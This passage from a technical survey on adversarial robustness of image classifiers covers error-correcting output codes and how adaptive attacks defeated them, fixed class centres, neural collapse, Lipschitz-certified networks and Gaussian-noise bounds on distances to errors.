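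Verma and Swami call it a fatal flaw that softmax is "certain almost everywhere in logit space". An attacker who pushes an image across the thin region between classes where softmax is uncertain usually gets a confident wrong answer.

Their remedy starts with a codeword $C_k$ for each class. The network passes every logit through a bounded unit $\sigma$, such as tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. It then compares the list of outputs with each codeword:

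$$p(k) = \frac{\max(\sigma(z)\cdot C_k,\,0)}{\sum_i \max(\sigma(z)\cdot C_i,\,0)}$$

If the codewords consist of +1s and −1s, the product $\sigma(z)\cdot C_k$ is high when the outputs agree with the codeword in most positions. Taking the maximum with zero prevents negative probabilities.

This enlarges the uncertain zone. Suppose two classes have the codewords (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the units range from 0 to 1. If both logits are large and positive, both units are close to 1 and each class gets a probability of about one half, so a whole quarter of the plane is now uncertain. In the opposite quarter, where both logits are negative, the rule behaves like softmax and brings no improvement. For example, with logits of −10 and −6, both rules give the second class a probability of 98%.

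In this example, the new rule changes only the confidence. Each unit's output rises with its logit, so the class with the highest logit still has the highest probability. The same network would therefore give every input the same label under either rule, with the same input margins. Any gain in margin has to come from the codewords or from how the network learns them.

### Ten classes with 16 bits

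The usual labels for ten classes are "one-hot" codewords, which have a 1 in the position for the correct class and 0 everywhere else. Any two of them differ in only two positions, so one wrong bit can leave the output equally close to two codewords. The code therefore can't correct any errors.

Verma and Swami take their codewords from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows differ in exactly half of their places. Ten rows of a 16-column matrix give ten codewords, each differing from every other in 8 places. This is the widest possible spacing because, by Plotkin's bound, any set of ten 16-bit codewords includes two that differ in at most 8 places.

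Suppose the right class is "cat", and the attacker flips only bits where the cat and dog codewords differ, which is the most damaging choice:

| Wrong bits | Score for cat | Score for dog |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 |

Nearest-codeword decoding therefore corrects any three wrong bits. Four can produce a tie and five can produce the wrong label.

The protection is weaker if several bits represent nearly the same task. Each bit divides the ten classes into two groups that the network has to learn to tell apart. The usual way to build a Hadamard matrix is to double a smaller one repeatedly. In the first ten rows of a 16-column matrix built this way, the first bit is the same for every class, so it carries no information. Each of bits 2 to 8 matches one of bits 10 to 16 on eight of the ten classes. For most pairs of classes, the 8 differing bits therefore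 represent only four tasks, two bits per task, and an attacker who defeats three of these tasks flips six bits.

Verma and Swami mention that one could also choose the code by how its columns correlate, but leave this for later work. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a similar defence that chooses its code this way. Its code matrix makes the two-group tasks as different from each other as possible, so that a change designed to flip one bit is less likely to flip others.

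### One input change can flip many bits

On a noisy line, errors in different bits are often roughly independent, so five errors are much rarer than one. An attacker, however, looks for a single change to the image that causes all five errors. Verma and Swami acknowledge in a footnote that adversarial changes aren't random, but still consider the analogy to a noisy line useful.

They connect outputs to inputs through the Jacobian $J$, the table of rates at which each logit changes with each input number. For a small input change $\delta x$, the logits change by about $\delta z = J\,\delta x$, and therefore

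$$\lVert\delta z\rVert \le \lVert J\rVert\,\lVert\delta x\rVert$$

where $\lVert J\rVert$ is the largest factor by which the network stretches any small change. Codewords that are farther apart require a larger $\delta z$. If $\lVert J\rVert$ is about the same with and without the code, the attacker's minimum $\delta x$ must also be larger. Verma and Swami report that $\lVert J\rVert$ was comparable on several image collections, but nothing in the method keeps it so.

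The protection a code provides depends on which directions flip its bits. Suppose every logit is linear and each bit flips after an input change of length $m$ in that bit's most effective direction. If five bits have directions at right angles to each other, flipping all of them takes a change of length $\sqrt5\,m$, or about $2.2m$. If all five have the same direction, a change of length $m$ flips them all, so the code adds no protection.

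To make the bits less dependent on each other, Verma and Swami train four separate networks, each producing a quarter of the codeword. The networks share no weights, but an attacker who knows all four can still search for one change to the input that affects them all.

### The first tests

Verma and Swami tested each part of the defence separately and in combination. These are their CIFAR-10 results under two attacks. The first is a gradient search with an l-infinity limit of 0.031 (about 8/255). The second, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it.

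| Code and decoding | Networks | Unchanged images | Gradient attack | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, softmax | One | 86.4% | 7.0% | 8% |
| One-hot, new rule | One | 86.5% | 6.0% | 14% |
| 16 bits, new rule | One | 86.6% | 9.9% | 8% |
| One-hot, new rule | Several | 87.7% | 10.0% | 24% |
| 16 bits, new rule | Four | 88.8% | 51.5% | 76% |
| 32 bits, new rule | Four | 89.1% | 57.4% | 78% |
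| 64 bits, new rule | Four | 89.6% | 60.1% | 76% |
| One-hot, adversarial training | One | 87.1% | 47.0% | 8% |

The decoding rule, the code and the separate networks each achieved little alone. Together they seemed to outperform the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues, with about a twentieth of its parameters and no loss of accuracy on unchanged images. Longer codes did even better, which would also have fitted Fort's hypothesis that larger output spaces favour robustness.

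The last column should have raised doubts, because the Carlini–Wagner attack in its usual form doesn't limit the size of the change, and a large enough change can turn any picture into a different one. If 76% of images are still classified correctly after such an attack, the attack's search has probably failed.

On MNIST, accuracy was still nearly 40% at an l-infinity limit of 0.5, which lets an attacker set every pixel to 0.5 and turn every digit into the same grey square. No classifier can label identical squares correctly more than about a tenth of the time, so the attack must have missed changes that work. Verma and Swami, however, argued from the same graph that the steep fall in accuracy at large limits ruled out gradient masking.

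### Why the first tests overstated robustness

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 13 published defences, including this one, and found successful attacks on all of them. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the program for the error-correcting defence passed each raw output (logit) through a bounded unit, then a logarithm, then softmax, and that the attack's loss applied a second logarithm. This sequence is numerically unstable. At a logit of 10, for example, a tanh unit has a slope of about $8\times10^{-9}$, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds its output to exactly 1. The gradient then vanishes, which causes gradient masking.

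Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack in two stages:

1. They removed the bounded units and the logarithm that followed them, and replaced the cross-entropy loss with one based on the gap between scores. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 20% at a limit of 0.031.
2. They ran a separate attack towards each of the nine wrong labels, with five random starts each, and counted a success at any of the 100 steps. Accuracy fell below 5%.

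The original figure was 57%, which matches the 32-bit version. The remaining accuracy is lower than the 7% that the undefended softmax network kept under the first, weaker attack, so these tests provide no evidence that the code improved robust accuracy at this limit. Tramèr and colleagues claim only that a defence needs stronger tests before anyone can credit it with robustness, not that the underlying idea is worthless.

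### Reaching a chosen codeword

A second re-evaluation, *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (Zhang, Tondi and colleagues, 2020), tested whether an attacker could reach a particular wrong class and measured how large the changes had to be. The researchers built their own networks with a separate branch for each bit. They found that an attack could change one bit and leave the others almost as they were, so the separate branches reduced the correlation between bits.

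They used this independence to design a new attack. If $t_i$ is the target codeword's value for bit $i$, the attack looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 - \lambda\,\min_i\,(2t_i z_i,\; c)$$

where $\lambda$ balances the two terms and $c$ sets how confident the wrong answer should be. The minimum selects the bit that agrees least with the target. The search corrects that bit, then moves to whichever bit is now the worst.

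Zhang and colleagues attacked 300 images from each of three collections, including GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The table shows their strongest settings, with the new attack on coded networks and the Carlini–Wagner attack on one-hot networks. The sizes are root-mean-square changes, measured in brightness steps and converted from the signal-to-noise ratios they report.

| Collection | Code length | Success, coded | Typical change, coded | Success, one-hot | Typical change, one-hot |
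|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16 bits | 98.6% | 3.1 | 100% | 2.6 |
| GTSRB | 32 bits | 93.3% | 2.9 | 81.5% | 1.9 |
| MNIST | 16 bits | 72.3% | 19.5 | 78% | 13.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the code made successful changes about 20% longer on average. This is a small increase given that 16-bit Hadamard codewords are twice as far apart in straight-line distance as one-hot codewords, if every output unit has the same range. Successful changes were 40% to 50% longer on the other two datasets, but the success rates also differ, so the averages cover different sets of images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the security gain is minor.

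Even the 20% may be too high. Some of the same researchers later developed an attack that moves all the outputs together, which Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe in *JMA*. If the network is nearly linear around the image, the shortest input change that moves the logits by $\delta z$ satisfies

$$\lVert\delta x\rVert^2 = \delta z^{\mathsf T}\,(JJ^{\mathsf T})^{-1}\,\delta z$$

The code influences how large $\delta z$ must be, but the change to the image needed to move the output in a given direction depends on $J$, which the network learns in training. The attack uses $J$ to find the point in the target class's region that requires the smallest change to the image, then moves the image's output towards that point, recomputing $J$ when necessary.

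On a 16-bit CIFAR-10 classifier, this attack reached the chosen class for all 200 test images. With the smallest step size, it took about 15 updates on average and typically changed the image by 2.7 brightness steps, almost the same as the 2.6 for the one-hot network in the earlier study. These figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different experiments. On traffic signs, the new attack succeeded 98% of the time with changes of about 3.1 steps, which were no smaller than before, so the longer code may have had some real benefit there.

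Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the enlarged uncertain zone could reveal an attack. Verma and Swami had found that their networks often gave low probability to the labels they chose for adversarial images, which suggested rejecting any image with an uncertain label. When Zhang and colleagues aimed only to change the label on CIFAR-10, the wrong class had an average probability of 0.546. When they raised $c$ from 0 to 5, the average rose to 0.993, higher than the 0.908 for unchanged images. These confident attacks required changes about 43% larger and succeeded on 82.7% of images, down from 88.0%. The uncertain zone therefore hinders the attacker, but not enough to make the attacks easy to detect.

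### Learned codes and weak attacks

More recent work has continued to develop the idea. Chou and Chen (2025), in *Contrastive ECOC*, let the network learn its codewords from the images. One part of their training loss separates the codewords of different classes, and another makes the bits less correlated. They claim superior robustness over two baselines, an ordinary network and one pretrained with SimCLR, a method that learns to recognise altered versions of the same image. Their CIFAR-10 results include three ways of learning the code:

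| Training | Unchanged images | One-step attack | Repeated gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.3% | 4.6% | 0% |
| SimCLR | 90.1% | 20.0% | 0.06% |
| Code fixed after pretraining | 90.1% | 39.8% | 2.4% |
| Code updated during training | 90.3% | 40.8% | 3.2% |
| New network trained on the updated code | 84.3% | 21.9% | 14.5% |

The code that did best against the one-step attack had only 3.2% accuracy when the attack took repeated steps. The most robust version reached 14.5%, but its accuracy on unchanged traffic signs was 57.9%, compared with 92% for the ordinary network.

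Chou and Chen give neither the size limit nor the number of steps for these attacks, so readers can't compare the figures with those for other defences. They also didn't design an attack for the learned code, although Tramèr and colleagues had shown five years earlier how much doing so could matter.

### Placing class centres as far apart as possible

A related defence sets a target point for each class in the network's last hidden layer. Here each image is a list of numbers called its features, and the final layer normally converts these into logits. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, fix one centre $\mu_k$ for each class before training. All the centres are the same distance from the origin, and the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. They call these Max-Mahalanobis centres. Training then pulls each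 image's features $z$ towards the centre of its class $y$ by minimising

$$\tfrac12\,\lVert z - \mu_y\rVert_2^2$$

and the classifier predicts the class with the nearest centre.

Pang and colleagues wanted tight clusters as well as wide spacing. They reasoned that robust learning needs many examples, and that dense clusters would give each image enough similar examples around it. Softmax training can instead spread the images thinly, because it can keep lowering its loss by pushing features farther out.

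They report the following accuracies on CIFAR-10, under a 50-step attack with a limit of 8/255:

| Training | Unchanged images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 92.9% | 3.6% |
| Randomly placed centres | 92.3% | 18.4% |
| Max-Mahalanobis centres | 92.7% | 24.8% |
| Adversarial, softmax | 83.7% | 47.8% |
| Adversarial, Max-Mahalanobis centres | 83.0% | 53.5% |

Even in these tests, the best spacing scored only 6.4 points higher than random centres, and most of the apparent gain came from the clustering.

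Tramèr and colleagues found that the highest logit in this defence was typically near 0 and the others near −200. These values follow from the distances between the class centres. Pang and colleagues placed the centres 10 units from the origin, so with ten classes the squared distance between any two is 222. If the logits are negative squared distances to the centres, an image whose features lie exactly at its class's centre has a logit of 0 for the right class and −222 for every other class. Softmax then assigns the wrong classes probabilities so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero, and an attack on the cross-entropy loss has no gradient to follow.

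Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then minimised the squared distance to each wrong centre in turn, and accuracy fell below 0.5% at a limit of 0.031. The 24% is for the network without adversarial training, so this test doesn't cover the version with it.

Tramèr and colleagues write that Pang and colleagues did no analysis with adaptive attacks, but Pang and colleagues describe such attacks in detail, including a targeted one that minimises the distance to a wrong centre. Their network kept 26.6% accuracy under that attack. The number of targets may account for much of the difference in results. An attack aimed at a single wrong class can fail even when the image is close to another class's region, whereas Tramèr and colleagues tried all nine wrong classes and needed only one success.

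### Ordinary training already spreads the classes out

Both defences assume that ordinary training leaves the classes badly spaced. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that it tends to space them almost perfectly. They trained three types of network on seven image collections, 480 networks in all, and continued long after the networks had learned to label nearly every training image correctly. During this late phase, four changes occurred together:

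- The features of all the training images in a class moved towards a single point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible.
- The weight vectors of the final layer lined up with the class means.
- The network's decisions came to match a simple rule that picks the class with the nearest mean.

In what Papyan and colleagues call neural collapse, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches $-1/(C-1)$ for $C$ classes, so with ten classes the angle approaches about 96 degrees. The decision regions in feature space then all have the same shape, each with its class mean in the middle.

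Pang and colleagues impose the same arrangement with their centres. Points that are all equally far from each other always form a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three points and a regular tetrahedron for four. Ten one-hot codewords, ten Hadamard codewords, ten Max-Mahalanobis centres and the ten class means of a fully collapsed network all form regular simplexes that differ only in size, position and orientation. A code or a set of fixed centres therefore can't improve the relative spacing of a collapsed network's classes. It can enlarge the whole arrangement, but that doesn't increase the input margin if the network's slopes grow in proportion.

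Papyan and colleagues report that robustness improved as the collapse progressed, and count this among the benefits of the symmetrical geometry. But standard networks remain extremely fragile. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) reports that a small adversarial change to an image makes its features "leap" towards another class's cluster, with only a slight deviation in angle. The features cross the wide gap that still separates the clusters.

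Robustness doesn't seem to require evenly spaced classes either. In the 2023 study, networks trained with TRADES showed much less collapse, although they fitted the training data equally well. TRADES had the highest accuracy at the usual attack limit in Ding and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10. A wide gap between classes produces a wide input margin only if there is also a limit on how fast the network's features can change as the image changes, and neither the codes nor the fixed centres provide one.

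## Turning an output margin into a guaranteed input margin

Unlike output codes, a network's Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how much a change to the image can affect the logits. In the l2 norm, a change of length $r$ moves the logit vector by at most $Lr$. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used this limit to turn an output margin into a certified radius.

### The certificate

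Let $M$ be the output margin of a correctly labelled image. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose a change of length $r$ lowers the correct logit by $a$ and raises a rival logit by $b$. The gap between them shrinks by $a+b$.
2. The whole list of logits moves by at most $Lr$, so $a^2+b^2 \le L^2r^2$.
3. Under this condition $a+b$ is largest when $a$ and $b$ both equal $Lr/\sqrt2$, which makes the sum $\sqrt2\,Lr$.
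4. Every rival starts at least $M$ below the correct logit, so none can overtake it while $\sqrt2\,Lr$ is less than $M$.

The label therefore can't change within a distance of

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

The $\sqrt2$ arises because either logit could move by $Lr$ on its own, but both can't move that far at once. With an output margin of 2 and $L=1$, the radius is $2/\sqrt2$, or 1.41. In the worst case, an input change of that length takes logits of 3 and 1 to 2 and 2.

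A wide output margin alone does not guarantee a wide input margin. Doubling every logit in this example raises the output margin to 4, but it also raises $L$ to 2, so the radius is still 1.41. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has an output margin of 10.2, but that margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A network with $L=1$ has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which by the formula requires an output margin of only 0.34.

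The certificate can be too cautious even when $L$ is exact. In the linear classifier for cats and dogs, suppose the dog logit is always zero and the cat logit is $g(x)$. Then $L$ is 0.554, and an output margin of 0.3 gives a certified radius of 0.38, although the true input margin is 0.54. Tsuzuku and colleagues' second version of the certificate bounds the slope of each difference between logits directly, without the factor of $\sqrt2$, and here it gives the true input margin of 0.54.

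### Why multiplying the layers gives a loose limit

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is NP-hard, but an upper bound is easy to find by multiplying the constants of all its layers. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any input. A ReLU unit never increases the distance between two inputs, so its constant is 1.

This product is usually far too large, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged. With ten such pairs in a row, the product is about a million, and the output still equals the input.

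Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this effect on a small, normally trained network. The product was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find by searching. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median distance at which an attack fooled the network was 0.97.

They addressed this by including the limit in training. For a chosen radius $c$, they add $\sqrt2\,cL$ to every wrong logit before computing the loss. The network can then reach a low loss only if the correct logit exceeds the others by enough to certify the radius $c$. Training can achieve this by widening the output margin or reducing $L$. After this training, the product was only 1.4 times the steepest slope found, and the median certified radius was 1.02.

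The method was less successful on a 16-layer network trained on house numbers. The median certified radius was 0.029, and accuracy on unchanged images was 96.4%, compared with 98.3% for ordinary training. Stricter settings and a small change to the design raised the radius to 0.08 but lowered the accuracy to 86%.

### Layers with a controlled slope

Later designs avoid most of the looseness by using layers that neither stretch nor shrink their inputs. An orthogonal matrix has this property because it only rotates or reflects. In a stack of orthogonal layers, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is 1, which is also the stack's true Lipschitz constant.

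Training normally changes the weights in ways that destroy orthogonality, and developers have tried several ways to preserve it:

- A penalty in the loss can pull each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, but it gives no strict limit because the matrix never quite gets there.
- A formula can turn any matrix of freely adjustable numbers into an orthogonal one. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use $I - 2V(V^{\mathsf T}V)^{-1}V^{\mathsf T}$, which reverses the directions spanned by the columns of $V$ and leaves the directions at right angles to them alone.
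- The training algorithm can move only among orthogonal matrices. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, multiply each matrix by a small rotation at every step, and correct the accumulated approximation errors once per pass through the data.

ReLU discards negative values, so it can shrink the distance between two inputs to zero. Many of these networks instead sort values in pairs, and LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of the values. Hu and colleagues also proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no ordinary convolutions and combines neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels by one position.

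The standard attention layers in language models have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network built from attention layers) with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Globally-Robust networks and the "uncertain" class

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build the certificate into the classifier by adding one extra class, which means "uncertain". Let $j$ be the class with the highest logit, and let $K_{ij}$ be an upper limit on how fast the gap between logits $j$ and $i$ can change. For a chosen radius $\varepsilon$, the extra logit is

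$$f_{\text{uncertain}}(x) = \max_{i\ne j}\,\bigl\{f_i(x) + \varepsilon K_{ij}\bigr\}$$

This is how high the strongest rival logit could rise, relative to the current logit $j$, after an input change of length $\varepsilon$. If logit $j$ is still higher, no such change can alter the label, and the network predicts class $j$. Otherwise it predicts "uncertain".

If the logits are 3, 1 and −2 and $K_{ij}=\sqrt2$ for every pair, then at $\varepsilon=1$ the extra logit is $1+1.41=2.41$, so the network predicts the first class. At $\varepsilon=1.5$ the extra logit is $1+2.12=3.12$, so the network predicts "uncertain". The prediction switches at $\varepsilon=1.41$, the radius worked out above.

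The extra class is a buffer zone that covers at least every point within $\varepsilon$ of the original boundary. Two inputs with different real labels are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, because otherwise their midpoint would lie within $\varepsilon$ of both and would need both labels. An attacker can still push an image into the buffer zone and make the network refuse to answer.

Training uses an ordinary loss in which "uncertain" is never the correct label, so the network is penalised for every training image that it mislabels or can't certify. The loss also discourages unnecessary steepness, since a smaller $K_{ij}$ lowers the extra logit.

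Leino and colleagues proved that a global limit can certify any finite set of points that local slopes can, even though $K_{ij}$ has to hold over the whole input space, including steep places far from any image. If a classifier's slopes near the points are enough to certify all of them at radius $\varepsilon$, points with different labels must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. The halfway boundary of the nearest-neighbour classifier is then more than $\varepsilon$ from every point. A function that measures the distance to this boundary has slope 1 everywhere, so it certifies the same points with a single global limit. As with the other results on separated samples, the proof doesn't cover new images or show that training will find such a function.

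Leino and colleagues compared their network on CIFAR-10 with two earlier certified methods, KW and BCP, at an l2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). KW uses convex outer bounds on the network's possible outputs, and BCP uses slope limits computed separately around each image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are both correctly labelled and proven robust at that radius.

| Training | Unchanged images | Under attack | Certified | Time to certify the test set |
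|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85.7% | 31.9% | 0.0% | – |
| KW | 60.1% | 56.2% | 50.9% | 42 minutes |
| BCP | 65.7% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 5.8 seconds |
| Globally-Robust | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% | 0.4 seconds |

For the Globally-Robust network, 10.8% of the test images survive the attack but have no certificate, partly because the calculated slope limit is loose. The limit was 15.8, but the steepest slope a search found was 11.0, and the average steepest slope near a test image was 3.7. Using 11.0 instead of 15.8 would give a certified accuracy of about 64%, but the certificates would no longer be proofs.

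### When the program doesn't match the proof

A certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it is flawed. Globally-Robust networks estimate each layer's spectral norm by the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes $L$ too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a later audit that found exploitable flaws in the reference program for these networks. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. Gram iteration avoids the power method's underestimation by approaching the norm from above.

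Rounding can also invalidate a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates for three normally trained networks, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search at the standard radii found none.

Someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added a huge constant to the values in the last hidden layer of each network and subtracted its effect in the next layer. These changes cancel in exact arithmetic, but the rounding errors remain. On CIFAR-10, 370 certificates at the standard radius, 7.9% of those issued, were then false. Murray's solution is to calculate a separate limit on the rounding error and require a correspondingly larger output margin.

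### The best certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

The certificates in this section are deterministic, unlike those based on random noise, which hold only with high probability. Among deterministic l2 methods, LipNeXt appears to have the highest published accuracies on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as of October 2026. Hu and colleagues compare it with BRONet, the network that Lai and colleagues built from their orthogonal layers, and with AOL, an earlier design by Prach and Lampert that uses almost orthogonal layers. Some networks also trained on images generated by a diffusion model. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

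| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Unchanged images | Certified at 0.14 | At 0.28 | At 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
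| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The ImageNet results include LiResNet, another earlier design:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius | Unchanged images | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 0.14 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
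| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3 points on ImageNet at the smaller radius, but this compares it with a BRONet trained without generated images. LipNeXt leads the BRONet trained with them by half a point and has more than 20 times as many parameters. LipNeXt also trains in low-precision arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues caution that whether its slope limit holds then depends on rounding throughout the process.

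The certified radii are small. A change of l2 length 0.14, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each colour value by about two thirds of a brightness step. Researchers tested the margin-trained networks with an l-infinity limit of 8/255, which allows l2 changes up to 12 times as long, so the robust accuracies of those networks aren't comparable with the certified accuracies here.

### Where the cost in clean accuracy comes from

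A slope limit doesn't by itself reduce accuracy on unchanged images. Dividing every logit of an ordinary network by the network's Lipschitz constant gives a network with $L=1$ and the same labels. The output margins shrink by the same factor, so the certified radii stay tiny. Accuracy can suffer when training for wide output margins under a fixed slope limit.

This argument assumes that layers with a controlled slope can represent the rescaled network. Brau and colleagues report that theorists have proved some such designs can approximate any function with $L=1$ and a single output, but that the question is still open for functions with several outputs. Lai and colleagues argue that the limited flexibility of these networks makes it hard to give every training image a wide margin. Their loss therefore gives less reward for margins that are already wide, which leaves more capacity for the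 other images.

On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt was 57.0% accurate on unchanged images when trained for a radius of 0.14, but 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. The architecture and slope limit were the same, so the 16-point difference comes from the training settings. AOL fits this pattern on CIFAR-10, with the lowest accuracy on unchanged images but the best certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 among networks trained without generated images.

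Lack of data explains part of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 in exchange for a guaranteed margin. Adding generated images to the training data raised the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt's accuracy on unchanged images by 3.2 points and its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 by 6 points. Doubling the number of parameters then improved both, whereas enlarging the network without generated images improved accuracy on unchanged images but lowered certified accuracy, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The doubled network classified 92.7% of unchanged images correctly, close to the 94.9% of the normally trained ResNet-18 in the curvature experiments. However, the ResNet-18 was much smaller and had no generated images, so this comparison understates the remaining loss.

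Network size still limits performance on ImageNet. In tests on 400 of its classes at a radius of 1, making LipNeXt four times wider raised accuracy on unchanged images from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no extra data. Increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers brought almost no improvement.

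## Measuring a region with random noise to guarantee a distance

A deterministic certificate requires a limit on the network's slope. Certifying with random noise works for any network, because it only requires adding noise to an image many times and counting the labels the network returns. The counts show how much of the image's surroundings each label occupies, which Fort's estimate of the number of regions couldn't show. A theorem about Gaussian noise converts these shares into distances.

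### Errors in noise imply nearby errors

Gaussian noise of level $\sigma$ changes each of an image's $d$ numbers by an independent random amount, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Nearly all the noisy copies lie at a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the original. At $\sigma = 0.1$, this distance is about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and 39 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

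Let $\Phi(t)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. Its inverse, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, is the point below which a share $p$ of the curve lies. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33, because 1% of the curve lies below −2.33.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to noisy copies of a single image. Suppose a classifier mislabels a share $m < 1/2$ of these copies.

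1. Expand the set of errors by adding every point within l2 distance $\varepsilon$ of it.
2. Among all sets that contain a share $m$ of the copies, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat surface) gains the least from this expansion.
3. An expanded half-space contains a share $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(m) + \varepsilon/\sigma)$ of the copies, so the expanded set of errors contains at least as many.
4. This share reaches one half when $\varepsilon = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(m)$.

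At least half of the noisy copies therefore lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(m)$ of an error. For $\sigma = 0.1$, the distances are:

| Share of noisy copies mislabelled | Half of the copies lie within |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 of an error |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |

Reducing the error rate by a factor of 10,000, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance. Ford and colleagues calculate that at $\sigma = 0.6$ the error rate would have to be below $10^{-15}$ to allow a distance of more than 5. A change of that length is hard to see on an ImageNet photograph, even when it is designed to be as visible as possible.

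Unlike the bound for the cube, this theorem needs no assumption about how real images are distributed, because the experimenter chooses the noise. But it applies to the noisy copies, not the original. Suppose the correct region is a ball of radius 5.71 around a CIFAR-10 image. At $\sigma = 0.1$, about 1% of the copies fall outside the ball, and a typical copy is only 0.17 from the nearest error, while the original is 5.71 away.

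### How well a flat boundary predicts real distances

If the boundary is flat, the same formula gives the exact input margin of the original image. Ford and colleagues tested whether it also works for deep networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies, then used a gradient attack to look for the error nearest to the original. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, and its errors were farther away than the formula predicted.

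The agreement is looser for individual images. For one CIFAR-10 picture, the predicted distance to an error was 0.081, and the attack found one at 0.159. (The noise error rate printed for this picture, 0.21%, implies a distance of 0.115.) For an ImageNet picture of a panda, the predicted distance to the label "miniature poodle" was 0.246, and the attack reached that label at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the boundary at that distance were flat, the classifier would label 38% of the noisy copies "indri".

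Ford and colleagues also attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each image. In all five networks they tested, the median distance to an error was close to the theorem's upper limit. The true distances may be shorter, because an attack can miss the nearest error.

They conclude that the closeness of adversarial examples is unsurprising, given how often networks fail in noise. This is persuasive for ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, but it leaves open why networks make errors in noise at all. Training on noisy images doesn't remove these errors. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with noise of level 0.15 labelled 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

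An adversarially trained MNIST network is an exception to the pattern. It resisted small l-infinity changes better than an ordinary network, but its accuracy under noise of level 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary one. Earlier work found that this network rounds each pixel towards black or white, which makes its boundary far from flat.

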